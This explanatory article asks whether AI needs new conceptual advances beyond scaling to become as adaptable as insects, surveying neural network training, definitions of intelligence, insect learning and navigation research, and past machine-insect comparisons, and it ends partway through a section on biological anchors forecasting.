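# Whether AI needs new paradigms, not only more scale, to become as adaptable as an insect

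## The claim and its terms

Most recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has come from neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, and much of it from building larger networks and training them on more data. Some researchers doubt that more scale alone will make a machine as adaptable as even a small-brained animal such as a honey bee, and think the field needs several new ideas first. Others expect larger versions of present systems to become that adaptable, or expect the new ideas to come so soon that needing them hardly matters.

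Adaptability here means how quickly, and with how little experience, a system learns to act well in situations it was not prepared for. This differs from overall capability. An ordinary chess program, for example, beats every human player but cannot learn any other game. The argument has four premises.

1. Insects adapt to new circumstances in ways that present machines do not.
2. Scaling, which means improving a model by using more parameters, data or computation while keeping the method largely the same, will not close that gap.
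3. Closing it will take several distinct conceptual advances.
4. Nobody can say with much confidence when such advances will come.

A reader who rejects the second premise can ignore the third and fourth, since larger machines would then be enough. Even after accepting the first three, a reader may still expect a short wait, because an advance that nobody can date might come next year. The wait also depends on how many advances are needed. If three are needed, and each independently has an even chance of arriving within ten years, the chance of having all three by then is one in eight. But the advances may well not be independent. One good idea can solve two problems, and the same money and people can work on all of them at once, which improves the odds.

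### How a neural network learns, and what scaling changes

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a picture or codes that stand for pieces of text. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. The weights are adjustable numbers that determine the network's output, and they make up nearly all of a model's "parameters". They start out random, so the output is useless at first.

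Training changes them step by step. Engineers feed in an example whose right answer they know: for a language model, a stretch of text with the next word hidden. The network produces a guess, and a formula called the loss turns the error into a single number, L. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every weight w, how much L would change if w changed slightly. Each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

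new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η sets the step size. The cycle repeats over an enormous number of examples. Developers usually then add reinforcement learning, in which the network produces answers or actions and training makes those that score highly more likely.

An AI system's weights have usually stopped changing by the time the public uses it, but the system can still respond to its current input. A language model shown three examples of an invented sorting rule may sort a fourth item correctly. This is in-context learning. It does not change the weights, so its effect ends when the examples drop out of the input. Continual learning happens during use and preserves what the system learned before. Animals learn this way all their lives, but most deployed AI systems do not. Much of the dispute over the second premise is about whether in-context learning can substitute for continual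 learning.

Scaling keeps this procedure the same but uses more weights, data and computation. *Are transformers truly foundational for robotics?* (Marshall and Barron, 2025) reports that a leading program for detecting objects in images has about 10 million to 80 million weights, while the versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 have from 8 billion to 405 billion. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. In a standard network, every example passes through every weight, so doubling both the weights and the data roughly quadruples the FLOP needed for training.

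### What counts as adaptability

Two definitions from AI research lie behind the term. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. Simplified, his formula gives a system credit for each task according to the ratio

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and averages the result over a range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task lies from anything the system has met. Priors are what the system knew at the outset, and experience is what it had to go through to learn the task. A program that masters a game after a million rounds scores worse than one that masters it after ten, even if they end up playing equally well.

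Pei Wang, another AI researcher, defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. The system he describes has finite computing power, may meet any kind of task and, like an insect in flight, has to act in real time. His definition therefore takes account of time and computation, which Chollet's formula leaves out. A machine that needs an hour's calculation in a data centre to solve an unfamiliar puzzle from two examples does well by Chollet's measure but rather badly by Wang's.

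Adaptability is different from having a large stock of skills. Suppose a delivery robot has detailed maps of ten thousand towns but is helpless in any town outside them. A second robot that starts with no maps, but can learn the streets of any town in one afternoon of driving, has far fewer skills but is far more adaptable.

The distinction between skill and adaptability is hard to apply to a bee. Marshall and Barron note that bees can fly without practice and can navigate their surroundings proficiently after twenty minutes of structured flight around the hive. Flying is an inherited skill, while learning the surroundings is adaptability, since no bee is born knowing where its hive is. Yet evolution shaped bees to learn this kind of thing, and Marshall and Barron describe animal brains as massively "pre-trained" on a planetary scale. Under Chollet's formula, such priors count against the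 bee. Training on much of the internet likewise counts against a language model, so a fair comparison has to account for the preparation of both. How much to discount each is open to argument, and the first premise is less obvious than the twenty-minute figure suggests.

### Paradigm shifts and their disputed border

The third premise refers to conceptual advances, and people who hold it often say that AI needs a new paradigm. This sense of the word comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, and his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. A paradigm is the set of methods, assumptions and standard problems that a field shares. Kuhn held that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", using the paradigm's accepted methods to solve the problems it defines. They put aside most anomalies, the results that don't fit. But when enough anomalies accumulate, or one proves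 important enough, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, rivals emerge, and one of them eventually replaces it. This replacement is a paradigm shift, and Kuhn's best-known example is the move from earth-centred to sun-centred astronomy. Kuhn distinguished such shifts from ordinary improvement because researchers afterwards ask different questions and judge the answers by different standards.

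Critics questioned Kuhn's distinction between normal and revolutionary science. The philosopher Margaret Masterman counted 21 senses of "paradigm" in his book, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that normal and revolutionary change differ only in degree. Kuhn conceded in a 1969 postscript that a revolution could be small and affect a community of perhaps fewer than 25 people. By that standard, a specialist in machine translation could fairly call the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, a revolution, while a colleague who still trained networks by backpropagation could just as fairly call it an improvement within the existing paradigm.

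AI researchers have tried to distinguish current methods from new paradigms. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a 2019 list by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, takes current methods to be known techniques involving no "qualitatively new ideas", though the group admits that it has no precise definition. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, from August 2019, Gleave, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, put the chance that small variants of current techniques would lead to human-level AI at 10 to 20%. His estimate rose to 40 to 50% when he asked instead whether a typical researcher of the day could read and understand a PhD thesis describing the eventual system, even if it used completely different algorithms. His beliefs about the technology were the same in both answers, and the estimate rose only because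 the second criterion was broader.

Scaling is also hard to define. More reinforcement learning of a familiar kind is clearly scaling, and a new rule for updating weights during use would be a new method, but much research falls in between. Each camp can therefore claim a success as evidence for its view. Anyone who wants to test the claim has to decide what counts as scaling before the results come in.

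### A strong, a middle and a weak form

People who say scaling is not enough may mean any of three things, and evidence for or against one is often irrelevant to the others.

The strong form of the claim is that scaling alone can never make AI as adaptable as an insect. Marshall and Barron come close to this when they describe structural faults in transformers. They argue that a transformer matches inputs to outputs by interpolating and extrapolating from its training set, is unreliable outside that set, and cannot dependably check its own reasoning because information runs through it in only one direction. The last point is weaker than it sounds, because a language model takes its own earlier output as input, so the whole system contains a loop even though each single pass does not. Marshall and Barron reply that models which write out chains of reasoning also fail, but the failure of one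 year's models is poor evidence about what the design can never do. Evolution also counts against any sweeping version of the strong form, since variation and selection, repeated on a vast scale, produced the bee. Defenders of the strong form therefore need to specify which methods they believe scaling cannot fix.

The middle form of the claim is that scaling might work but would be impractically expensive. Marshall and Barron offer more support for this form. They expect steady gains in performance to need exponentially growing amounts of data, and robot data is expensive to collect because, unlike text, it isn't already available on the internet. Simulation reduces experimental time but adds computing time. If the computation required grows as e^(bt) and the computation available grows as e^(at), the burden eases only when a is larger than b. They grant that better algorithms have been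 cutting costs quickly. Even so, they think no computer could repeat evolution's training run, which involved trillions of individual animals over hundreds of millions of years. That rules out one very expensive route but gives little reason to doubt cheaper ones, such as their own proposal to study the finished brain and copy how it works. The middle form also depends on what people will pay. A large company may accept a cost that looks absurd to a university, and the same cost may look reasonable ten years later.

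The weak form of the claim is only that new ideas would make AI as adaptable as an insect sooner than scaling alone would. It can be true even if scaling eventually succeeds, so it is the easiest form to defend and the least exciting. The Poggio Lab at MIT runs a seminar series on which principles of intelligence academic researchers can still discover and use in working systems, and a person can think that question worth asking without believing that scaling will fail. A bee's tiny energy consumption is good evidence for the weak form, some evidence for the middle form, and almost none for the strong form.

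### Who holds which premise

The insect version of the argument has no clear originator, so its premises are best credited separately. AI Impacts' interviews come close to the argument without stating it. In *Conversation with Steve Potter* (2015), Potter, a neuroengineer at Georgia Tech, suggests that designers of self-driving cars could learn from how a bee responds to a similar situation, but he does not say that scaling will fall short of a bee. Gleave discusses human-level AI and does not mention insects.

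Marshall and Barron defend the first most plainly. In the public talk *How to Build a Mind*, Marshall (2026) again contrasted the flexible behaviour of insects with AI's heavy use of data and energy. Marshall is a founder of and shareholder in Opteran, a company that develops robot software modelled on insect brains, and Barron is an unpaid member of its academic advisory board. These ties are a reason to check their comparisons carefully, but do not make them wrong.

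The best-known statement close to the second premise is *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022). It reports that many leading AI researchers think "major breakthroughs" are needed before machines can do all that a human, or even a mouse, can do, and that a growing number doubt that scaling alone will suffice. Its 27 signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, both pioneers of modern neural networks. They point to programs that beat people at *Breakout* but fail when someone slightly alters the rules or changes a few pixels. They also judged that continual learning, learning from single examples and several other lines of research had not come close to the flexibility of most animals. These assessments date from 2022. A mouse also has a far larger brain than any insect, so a machine could fall short of a mouse and still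 match a fly. The paper does include flies, along with worms, fish, rodents and primates, in its proposed "embodied Turing test". An artificial animal passes this test if observers cannot tell its behaviour from that of the real one.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) supports the third premise by arguing that each of AI's major designs, from early networks to transformers, brought new abilities, and that none of these designs came from scaling the one before it. It also identifies three separate gaps in what present systems can do. Gleave had listed memory, transfer from one task to another, the move from simulation to real robots, and the number of examples needed for learning, and he could not see "one simple trick" that would fix them all. He conceded that it was somewhat plausible that 10,000 times more computation would help a great deal. The 2019 list from AI Impacts is longer and includes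 causal models, common sense and the hierarchical structure of language, but it is about human-level AI. Matching a bee may take fewer advances than matching a person, since a bee doesn't need grammar.

The fourth premise divides people who agree on the rest. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist quoted in the same list, suspects that human-level AI will take hundreds of years. He compares it to the search for gravitational waves, which took 99 years from prediction to detection. Gleave told AI Impacts that nobody can force an insight like a completely new way of doing AI. Zador and colleagues are much more hopeful. They want money and training for researchers who know both neuroscience and AI, which they expect to speed up the advances. Marshall and Barron also think the time is right, given how much biologists now know about brains.

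On the other side, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2017 that it now seemed possible to build a machine that replicates human behaviour without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. If that is right, the same should hold for insects, although a machine could in principle copy what people do and still learn more slowly than they do. People often cite Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) in support of scaling. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods which use growing computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His argument is a reason not to copy the bee's brain part by part, but it doesn't rule out the need for new ideas, since the methods he praised were once new themselves. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, has long forecast human-level machines by 2029 and expects growing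 knowledge of the brain to help bring them about, so he can accept that new ideas are needed without expecting a long wait. Potter thought in 2015 that Kurzweil had badly underestimated the brain, and estimated that a robot butler that could pass as human was more than a hundred years away.

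## How insects adapt

A honey bee's brain fills about one cubic millimetre. Popular accounts give it a million neurons and a billion synapses, the connections through which one neuron influences another. Marshall and Barron say it has fewer than a million neurons and an unknown number of synapses, which they infer from the fruit fly to be fewer than half a billion. They also call the bee brain's power consumption "infinitesimal" compared with that of a transformer-based model, though they give no measurement.

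Marshall and Barron attribute this efficiency to the structure of the bee's brain, which consists of modules that are each specialised for one kind of problem before the bee has any experience of it. Biologists can now trace several kinds of adaptation through particular neural circuits, including learning what is good or harmful, keeping track of the way home, and walking with a missing leg.

### Learning from a few trials

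Insects store most associations between a smell and its consequences in the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures named after their shape. Biologists know them best in the fruit fly, which learns to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock. The learning takes four steps.

1. Sensory neurons on the antennae and mouthparts detect the smell. There are about 1,200 on each side of the head, and about 150 relay neurons pass their signals on.
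2. The signals reach the Kenyon cells, which are the mushroom body's own neurons. There are about 2,500 on each side, and any one smell activates only about 5% of them.
3. The shock activates other neurons, which release dopamine, a chemical signal, into parts of the mushroom body.
4. Where dopamine arrives while a Kenyon cell is active, that cell's synapse onto an output neuron weakens.

*Induction of aversive learning through thermogenetic activation of Kenyon cell ensembles* gives the cell counts, and *Pairing-Dependent Plasticity in a Dissected Fly Brain Is Input-Specific* describes the weakening. The Kenyon cells feed only 34 output neurons or output neuron types, according to *Selective suppression and recall of long-term memories in Drosophila*, and these neurons steer behaviour.

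Weakening a synapse can teach a fly to stay away because some output neurons promote approach. In *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection*, researchers artificially switched on certain output neurons and the flies moved closer. Dopamine in the same regions taught flies avoidance. A shock therefore makes the smell less able to trigger approach, so the fly tends to avoid it. Sugar makes the smell less able to trigger avoidance, by acting in regions whose output neurons drive flies away.

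In simplified form, the rule for each synapse is

new w = old w − η × k × d

where w is the strength of the synapse, k is the activity of the Kenyon cell, d is the amount of dopamine and η again sets the step size. If either k or d is zero, nothing changes. Backpropagation, by contrast, has to trace an error back through every layer of a network. A synapse in the mushroom body needs only two signals, both present on the spot, and this rule changes only the last layer of connections.

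*Visualization of learning-induced synaptic plasticity in output neurons* reports that after a single pairing of a smell with a shock, a fly avoids the smell and an output neuron receives weaker input. The results support computer models in which output neurons send feedback to dopamine neurons. Learning levels off once the fly expects the shock, and the fly can unlearn the association if the shock stops coming. Parts of the mushroom body also differ in how they write and update memories, according to *Dopaminergic neurons write and update memories with cell-type-specific rules*. A fly can thus draw on both its latest experience and a longer run of earlier ones.

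Activating only a small share of cells for each smell helps protect old memories. Suppose there are 2,000 Kenyon cells and each smell activates a random 100. Two smells then share about five cells on average, so learning that one is dangerous hardly changes the response to the other. Similar smells share more cells, but sparse activity still limits how much new learning disrupts old memories, which is part of what continual learning requires.

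Real synapses change less uniformly than in the formula. *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity* found that signals at some contact points grew while others shrank, depending on how strongly each had responded at the start. Bees have far more Kenyon cells than flies, but sources disagree on how many. *In Search for the Retrievable Memory Trace in an Insect Brain* gives about 300,000 in each mushroom body, of which about 10% respond to a smell, while *Olfactory navigation in arthropods* gives 180,000 in the whole brain.

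A fly can learn from one trial partly because it has so little to learn. It can already approach and flee, and training only redirects its inborn response to a smell, as *Activity of Defined Mushroom Body Output Neurons Underlies Learned Olfactory Behavior* describes. *Olfactory navigation in arthropods* reports that when researchers chemically destroyed insects' mushroom bodies, the insects lost their learned aversions but kept the inborn ones. Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game from one round would be much harder.

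### Finding the way home

A bee that has zigzagged from flower to flower can fly more or less straight back to the hive. It keeps a running estimate of the direction and distance home, which biologists call path integration. The pattern of polarised light around the sun serves as a compass. The bee gauges its speed from optic flow, the movement of the surroundings across the eye, which quickens as the bee flies faster. *Optic flow based spatial vision in insects* identifies the central complex, in the middle of the brain, as the likely place where insects combine direction and speed.

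*Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* sets out a model of how the bee's central complex could do it. On each side of the brain, eight groups of cells stand for eight compass directions, 45 degrees apart. Activity is highest in the group closest to the bee's heading and falls off smoothly around the ring. A second population of cells adds up the distance travelled in each direction. At every moment, the total for direction φ grows in proportion to

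speed × cos(heading − φ)

If the bee flies 300 metres east and then 400 metres north, the total for east reaches 300, the total for north reaches 400 and the total for north-east reaches about 495. The eight totals together describe an arrow 500 metres long, pointing between north and north-east. The bee gets home by flying 500 metres the opposite way, so it has to remember only the totals and not its path.

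An insect that stores this arrow when it finds food can use it later to return. *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* (Le Moël, Stone and colleagues, 2019) showed in a computer model that small additions to the circuit would allow this. The same additions would let the insect take a shortcut it had never flown between two food sources. If arrow a leads from the nest to the first source and arrow b leads from the nest to the second, the shortcut from the first to the second is b − a. Insects do take such shortcuts, but the paper describes the additions as hypothetical.

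Evidence for the compass is firmer. Cope, Sabo and colleagues (2017), in *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion*, cite experiments on fruit flies and cockroaches in which brain activity followed the animal's orientation in a virtual arena. Several rival models of the adding-up stage remain. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* found that the fly's wiring could in principle do the arithmetic, a result that fits more than one of these models.

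Small errors in heading and speed build up over a long flight, so path integration may bring an insect only near its nest. Remembered views help it find the rest of the way. The insect learns how the surroundings look near the nest or along a route, and on a later trip it moves so that the current scene matches what it remembers. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* (Goulard, Heinze and Webb, 2023) combined path integration with sensory guidance in a simulation. An insect's view of a target is often cluttered or intermittent, and path integration gave these scattered signals a fixed point of reference. The simulated insect became better at approaching a target and following a route.

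The compass and the adding circuit are inborn, so a young bee only has to learn places and views. This helps explain how twenty minutes of flight around the hive can be enough preparation.

### Walking after losing a leg

*From Crystallized Adaptivity to Fluid Adaptivity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schilling, Ritter and Ohl, 2019) describes Walknet, a computer model of insect walking in which each leg has its own controller. Each controller only switches its leg between swinging forward and staying on the ground to push. The gait emerges from local interactions between the controllers and is not stored anywhere in the system. If a single central program instead moved the six legs in a fixed order, losing a leg would leave a gap in the sequence.

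When an insect walks fast on flat ground, it typically lifts three legs while the other three support its body. In a curve, the inside hind leg may barely move and serve as a pivot. If a leg is missing, the controllers for the remaining legs still respond to the body and to one another, so their timing shifts. A robot with similar local rules settled into a four-legged gait in all ten trials after researchers removed both middle legs, according to *A Minimal Model Describing Hexapedal Interlimb Coordination*.

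Living insects vary more than one would expect from the model. Many keep walking after an amputation, and *Leg amputation modifies coordinated activation of the middle leg muscles* traced the adjustment in crickets to changes in how the middle leg muscles work together. *Sensorimotor delays constrain robust locomotion in a 3D kinematic model* reports that slow-walking stick insects depend heavily on feedback from their legs, whereas fast-running cockroaches rely more on central control and body mechanics. It also reports that amputation disturbs coordination in fruit flies at low speeds. Local control therefore explains much of the adjustment, but its importance depends on species and speed, and recovery can be incomplete.

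This kind of adaptation need not involve learning. The rules that govern each leg stay the same, and the insect behaves differently because its situation has changed. Schilling and colleagues call this quick adjustment "fluid adaptivity" and contrast it with the slow "crystallized adaptivity" of training or evolution. In-context learning in a language model is fluid in the same sense.

### Moving in order to see

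Bees recognise patterns more easily because of how they fly past them. MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues (2025) modelled the bee's visual system in *A neuromorphic model of active vision* to find out how this movement helps.

The simulated eye passes sideways across a pattern and takes five overlapping samples. Layers of neurons reduce 5,625 points of light to the activity of 50 cells. Each cell receives the five samples with different delays, so that they arrive together, and responds most strongly to an edge at a certain angle moving at a certain speed. These preferences emerged without any reward as the model scanned pictures of flowers and natural scenes, 50,000 samples in all, and were not set by hand. A simplified mushroom body then learned which patterns to choose and which to reject.

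In the main test, twenty simulated bees had to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, which is the same shape turned by 45 degrees. Each bee saw each pattern 100 times during training. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| How the simulated bee viewed the pattern | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Scanned the lower left corner at normal speed | at least 98% |
| Scanned the lower half at normal speed | at least 96% |
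| Scanned too fast | 70% |
| Scanned the whole pattern at normal speed | 60–63% |
| Did not move | 60% |

Scanning the whole pattern activated many of the same cells for both signs. When only the lower half was in view, the two signs activated more distinct sets of cells, which made them easier for the mushroom body to tell apart. Real bees also scan the lower part of these signs, so they can distinguish them with a smaller network than they might otherwise need.

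In the University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*, Lars Chittka, one of the researchers, calls the number of neurons needed "staggeringly small". The model could recognise human faces with 36 final cells, though not with 16. But that count leaves out the thousands of simulated light receptors and hundreds of other neurons that feed those cells. The scanning path came from observations of real bees, so the model explains why a good scan helps but not how a bee finds one. The model also failed on patterns that real bees can learn, in which the arrangement of lines across four quarters matters.

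Honey bees' faster decisions can be more accurate than their slower ones. Scientific American's *Bees Are Astonishingly Good at Making Decisions* describes an experiment with coloured card "flowers" that differed in how likely they were to hold syrup. The bees took 0.6 seconds on average to make correct choices and 1.2 seconds to make mistaken ones, although animals usually take longer to decide accurately. The researchers could reproduce the result with a cautious rule that accepts a flower only if the evidence is convincing at a glance and otherwise rejects it. A bee that follows this rule misses some good flowers but wastes little time on bad ones.

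### Bumblebees on unnatural tasks

Bees have to find flowers and get home, so they could easily have evolved abilities specific to both tasks. Tasks that bees don't encounter in nature are a better test of adaptability.

Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017), in *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, taught bumblebees that a ball in a particular spot meant a reward. They then moved the ball away, and a bee had to bring it back to get sugar water. Before trying, ten bees watched a trained bee do this three times (Milius, 2017, *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal*). A second group saw a hidden magnet move the ball, and a third saw no movement. The bees that had watched a trained bee succeeded in 99% of trials, in an average of 47 seconds, compared with 78% and 84 seconds for the magnet group and 34% and 96 seconds for the third group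 (Los Angeles Times, 2017).

The demonstrator bees had always moved the farthest of three balls, because the researchers had glued down the other two. In the test all three were loose, and the observers tended to take the nearest one, even when it was black instead of yellow. They had evidently learned the purpose of the task, not just which movements to copy. It is less certain how much insight this required, since a bee that grabbed the first ball it reached would also appear to have improved on the demonstration. The biologist Dave Goulson told Milius that bumblebees drag nest material backwards in a similar way. The movement may therefore be natural, even though its use here was new.

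In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) gave bees a harder task. To open a box, a bee had to push a blue tab aside, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab to uncover sugar solution. Three colonies had access to closed boxes without a trained bee to learn from, two for 36 hours and one for 72, and no bee opened a box. The researchers then paired 15 untrained bees with trained demonstrators, and five of the 15 learned both steps.

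This is good evidence of social learning but poor evidence of fast learning. The five successful bees were present while their partners opened about 170 boxes on average, whereas three demonstrations were enough for bees to learn the ball task. All five had partners that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement, and none of the five bees whose partners made two separate pushes succeeded. Bridges and colleagues suggest that the single movement brought the unrewarded step close enough to the sugar for a bee to connect the two. Each demonstrator took about two days to train and needed a temporary reward under the blue tab.

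Few bumblebees seem to invent their own solutions to some simpler tasks, either. *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* (Alem, Perry and colleagues, 2016) reports that when a reward was out of reach on the end of a string, only a small minority of bumblebees worked out how to get it without help.

A June 2026 study in *Science*, described in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* (Prisco, 2026), found a much higher success rate without a demonstrator. Bees first fed from a blue artificial flower on the floor of an arena too low for flight, with a foam ball nearby. Next, the ball covered the flower and they had to push it off. Finally, the researchers moved the flower to the ceiling, beyond the bees' reach. About 75% of bees that had been through both earlier stages rolled the ball underneath, climbed on it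 and reached the flower.

Akshaye Bhambore, the lead author, told Prisco that the bees did this without training or trial and error. That somewhat overstates the result, because the bees had already earned a reward by pushing the ball, though they had never used it as a step. Olli Loukola, the senior author, says in NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026) that some bees needed more time and made more errors. He concedes that bees like rolling balls, so some might have solved the first version while playing.

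Further tests addressed this objection. Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates* reports that 16 of 22 bees rolled the ball through an opening to a flower they could not see. In another test, bees saw a flower above one of two compartments before the researchers hid it, and 23 of 30 rolled the ball into the correct compartment. A group guessing at random would do that well less than once in 300 attempts. Seven of the 23 tried the wrong side first, but random play is still an unlikely explanation for the overall result. The bees apparently remembered where the flower was and moved the ball accordingly, which is much more than a fixed response to something in view.

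### Rigid routines and inborn skill

For decades, writers who doubted that insects are flexible pointed to a digger wasp. In the nineteenth century, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described how the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out to pull the cricket inside. When Fabre moved the cricket a short way off during the inspection, the wasp brought it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. He repeated this about forty times with the same result. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless repetition, after the wasp's genus, *Sphex*.

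Fabre also reported that wasps from another colony gave up the inspection after two or three interruptions and dragged the cricket straight in. The philosopher Fred Keijzer argued in 2013 that later authors repeatedly told the anecdote but left this part out. Fabre's observations are fair evidence that a wasp can get stuck in a routine, but they do not establish that wasps in general cannot break out of one.

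The bumblebee experiments provide more recent examples of rigidity. Even demonstrators that had mastered the two-step box often pushed the blocked red tab before the blue one. In *Prior associations affect bumblebees' generalization performance in a tool-selection task* (2022), Chow, Lehtonen and colleagues trained bees to choose a ball that matched the colour of a goal. How well the bees then matched new colours depended on which colours they had trained with. Different training colours could therefore have led to a different conclusion about whether bees grasp the rule.

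Inborn behaviour is also easy to mistake for adaptability, and the reverse. Biologists once thought that the dance with which honey bees tell their nestmates where food is was purely instinctive, but Bridges and colleagues note that social influences appear to shape at least parts of it. No single percentage could describe how much of an insect's behaviour is inborn, because most of the learning described here fills in details that an inborn circuit leaves open, such as whether a smell means danger or where the hive is. This makes learning fast but limits what an insect can learn. The ball experiments are the hardest to explain this way, so they are the best evidence that insects can adapt beyond the problems their ancestors faced, although much of that evidence comes from a few small laboratory studies of one species.

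### What "insect adaptability" covers

A person who says that a machine is less adaptable than an insect may have any of these abilities in mind:

- learning from one or a few experiences that a smell, colour or sight signals reward or harm;
- revising that association when circumstances change, while keeping other memories intact;
- keeping track of the way home during a journey through unfamiliar surroundings;
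- learning places and routes quickly, and taking shortcuts between them;
- adjusting movement at once to rough ground or an injured body;
- moving so that a pattern becomes easier to recognise;
- choosing quickly when the evidence is incomplete;
- learning a new task by watching another animal;
- using a familiar object in a new way to reach a goal, for which the evidence is newest and most open to dispute.

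## Measuring machines against insects

Since the 1980s, researchers have called machines "insect-level" because of their computing power, a few behaviours or a general impression. The label appeals to forecasters because they can use the dates when computers match insects and then mice to project when computers will match people. But computing power is a poor guide to how quickly a machine learns something new.

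### Insect-sized computers

The best-known ranking of machines against animals is in the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He charted the computing power of different animals' brains and judged the laboratory computers of the day roughly equal to an insect's nervous system. He also called the behaviour of AI systems insect-like and expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

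Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because computers could already imitate part of its work. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his later account, gives about a billion operations per second for the retina's detection of edges and motion. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 10 trillion for the whole brain. AI laboratories then had machines that performed about a million instructions per second, or 1 MIPS. He predicted from falling prices that a $10,000 computer would reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030.

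Estimates of where insects fall on this scale vary. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, wrote that AI had been stuck for decades at an "insect brainpower of 1 MIPS". But the same chapter equates one neuron with 1,000 instructions per second and gives insects a hundred thousand neurons, or 100 MIPS in total. At that rate, a honey bee, with almost a million neurons, would need nearly 1,000 MIPS. *AI's Sudden Boil* describes 1 MIPS as less than insect power.

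Moravec also thought that insect nervous systems were hardwired from birth. By that standard, a machine could equal an insect without being able to learn. Flies and bees do learn, so his comparison left out the ability now in dispute.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the comparison to explain why AI had stalled in the 1970s and 1980s. He wrote that computers then had about as much power as insects and "achieved approximately insect-level intelligence", but he named no program or insect. He mainly argued that weak hardware had held AI back and that faster machines would revive it, which looks right in hindsight. But the revival shows only that computing power mattered, and no evidence suggests that a 1970s program could do what a bee does.

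The economist Robin Hanson pressed Moravec on this link in an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). He asked whether, if the typical researcher's computer set the pace, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing the rest. Computer chess came close to testing this. According to *AI's Sudden Boil*, computer companies gave chess researchers access to their most powerful machines, while other AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. The extra power made the chess programs much stronger but not more adaptable.

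### Brooks's plan to start with insects

Rodney Brooks took the comparison more seriously than Moravec or Bostrom. He planned to build robots that matched insects and then use what he learned to build human-like ones.

Most robots of the early 1980s built an internal model of their surroundings, planned a route through it and then moved. This was slow, and it failed whenever the model was wrong. Brooks instead stacked simple behaviours in layers, each with its own connection from sensors to motors. In his first version, the bottom layer moved the robot away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override signals in a lower one, but the lower one kept running. If the third layer failed, the robot would still wander and avoid obstacles.

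His six-legged robot Genghis, built in the late 1980s, applied the same idea to walking. Some layers made it stand and step, while others adjusted its legs to rough ground or lifted them higher over obstacles. Another layer made it follow people by detecting their body heat. As in Walknet, no central plan set the gait.

Genghis could therefore adjust its movement at once to uneven ground, much as an insect does. It did not learn where its home was or which smells meant danger, and the network that made it walk did not change with experience. Brooks claimed only that his robots showed important aspects of insect intelligence or fell just short of it. Even so, he judged them close enough to begin a humanoid robot, Cog, in 1993. Cog did not lead to human-like intelligence, so the second half of the plan failed.

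Layered control was very successful. Brooks, in *Peer Review*, reports that it led directly to the Roomba vacuum cleaner, with over 30 million sold, and that a descendant of the method now controls characters in most video games. These systems cope with variation their designers foresaw, such as a chair in a new place, which is different from learning a new behavior, as a bee does when it learns to roll a ball for sugar.

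Two participants in a later online debate disagreed about whether this history should make people suspicious of new claims. One argued that the examples of Moravec, Bostrom and Brooks showed how easily people find insect-level intelligence when they expect it and focus on what machines can already do. The other replied that people had often used "insect-level intelligence" just to mean "pretty dumb", so it was unfair to treat it as a failed measurement. Neither cited a rigorous test. The second participant thought that simulated robots moved roughly as well as insects, but admitted that this impression came from loose comparisons, online videos and a few book chapters.

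### The biological anchors method

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned the old ladder into an explicit forecast of when "transformative AI" would arrive. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes this as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and concentrates on systems that could automate scientific and technological progress. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, Cotra's method treats computation as a key bottleneck. In outline, it has four steps.

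1. Estimate the computing power of the human brain in FLOP/s, and assume that a transformative model needs roughly as much to run.
2. Estimate the total FLOP needed to train such a model. The total rises if the model has to learn tasks that take weeks or years instead of seconds.
3. Project how much computation developers will be able to afford, allowing for bigger budgets, cheaper chips and algorithms that get more from each FLOP.
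4. Find the year in which the amount available overtakes the amount needed.

If growth is steady, the last step is a single formula:

year = 2020 + log(R ÷ C) ÷ log g

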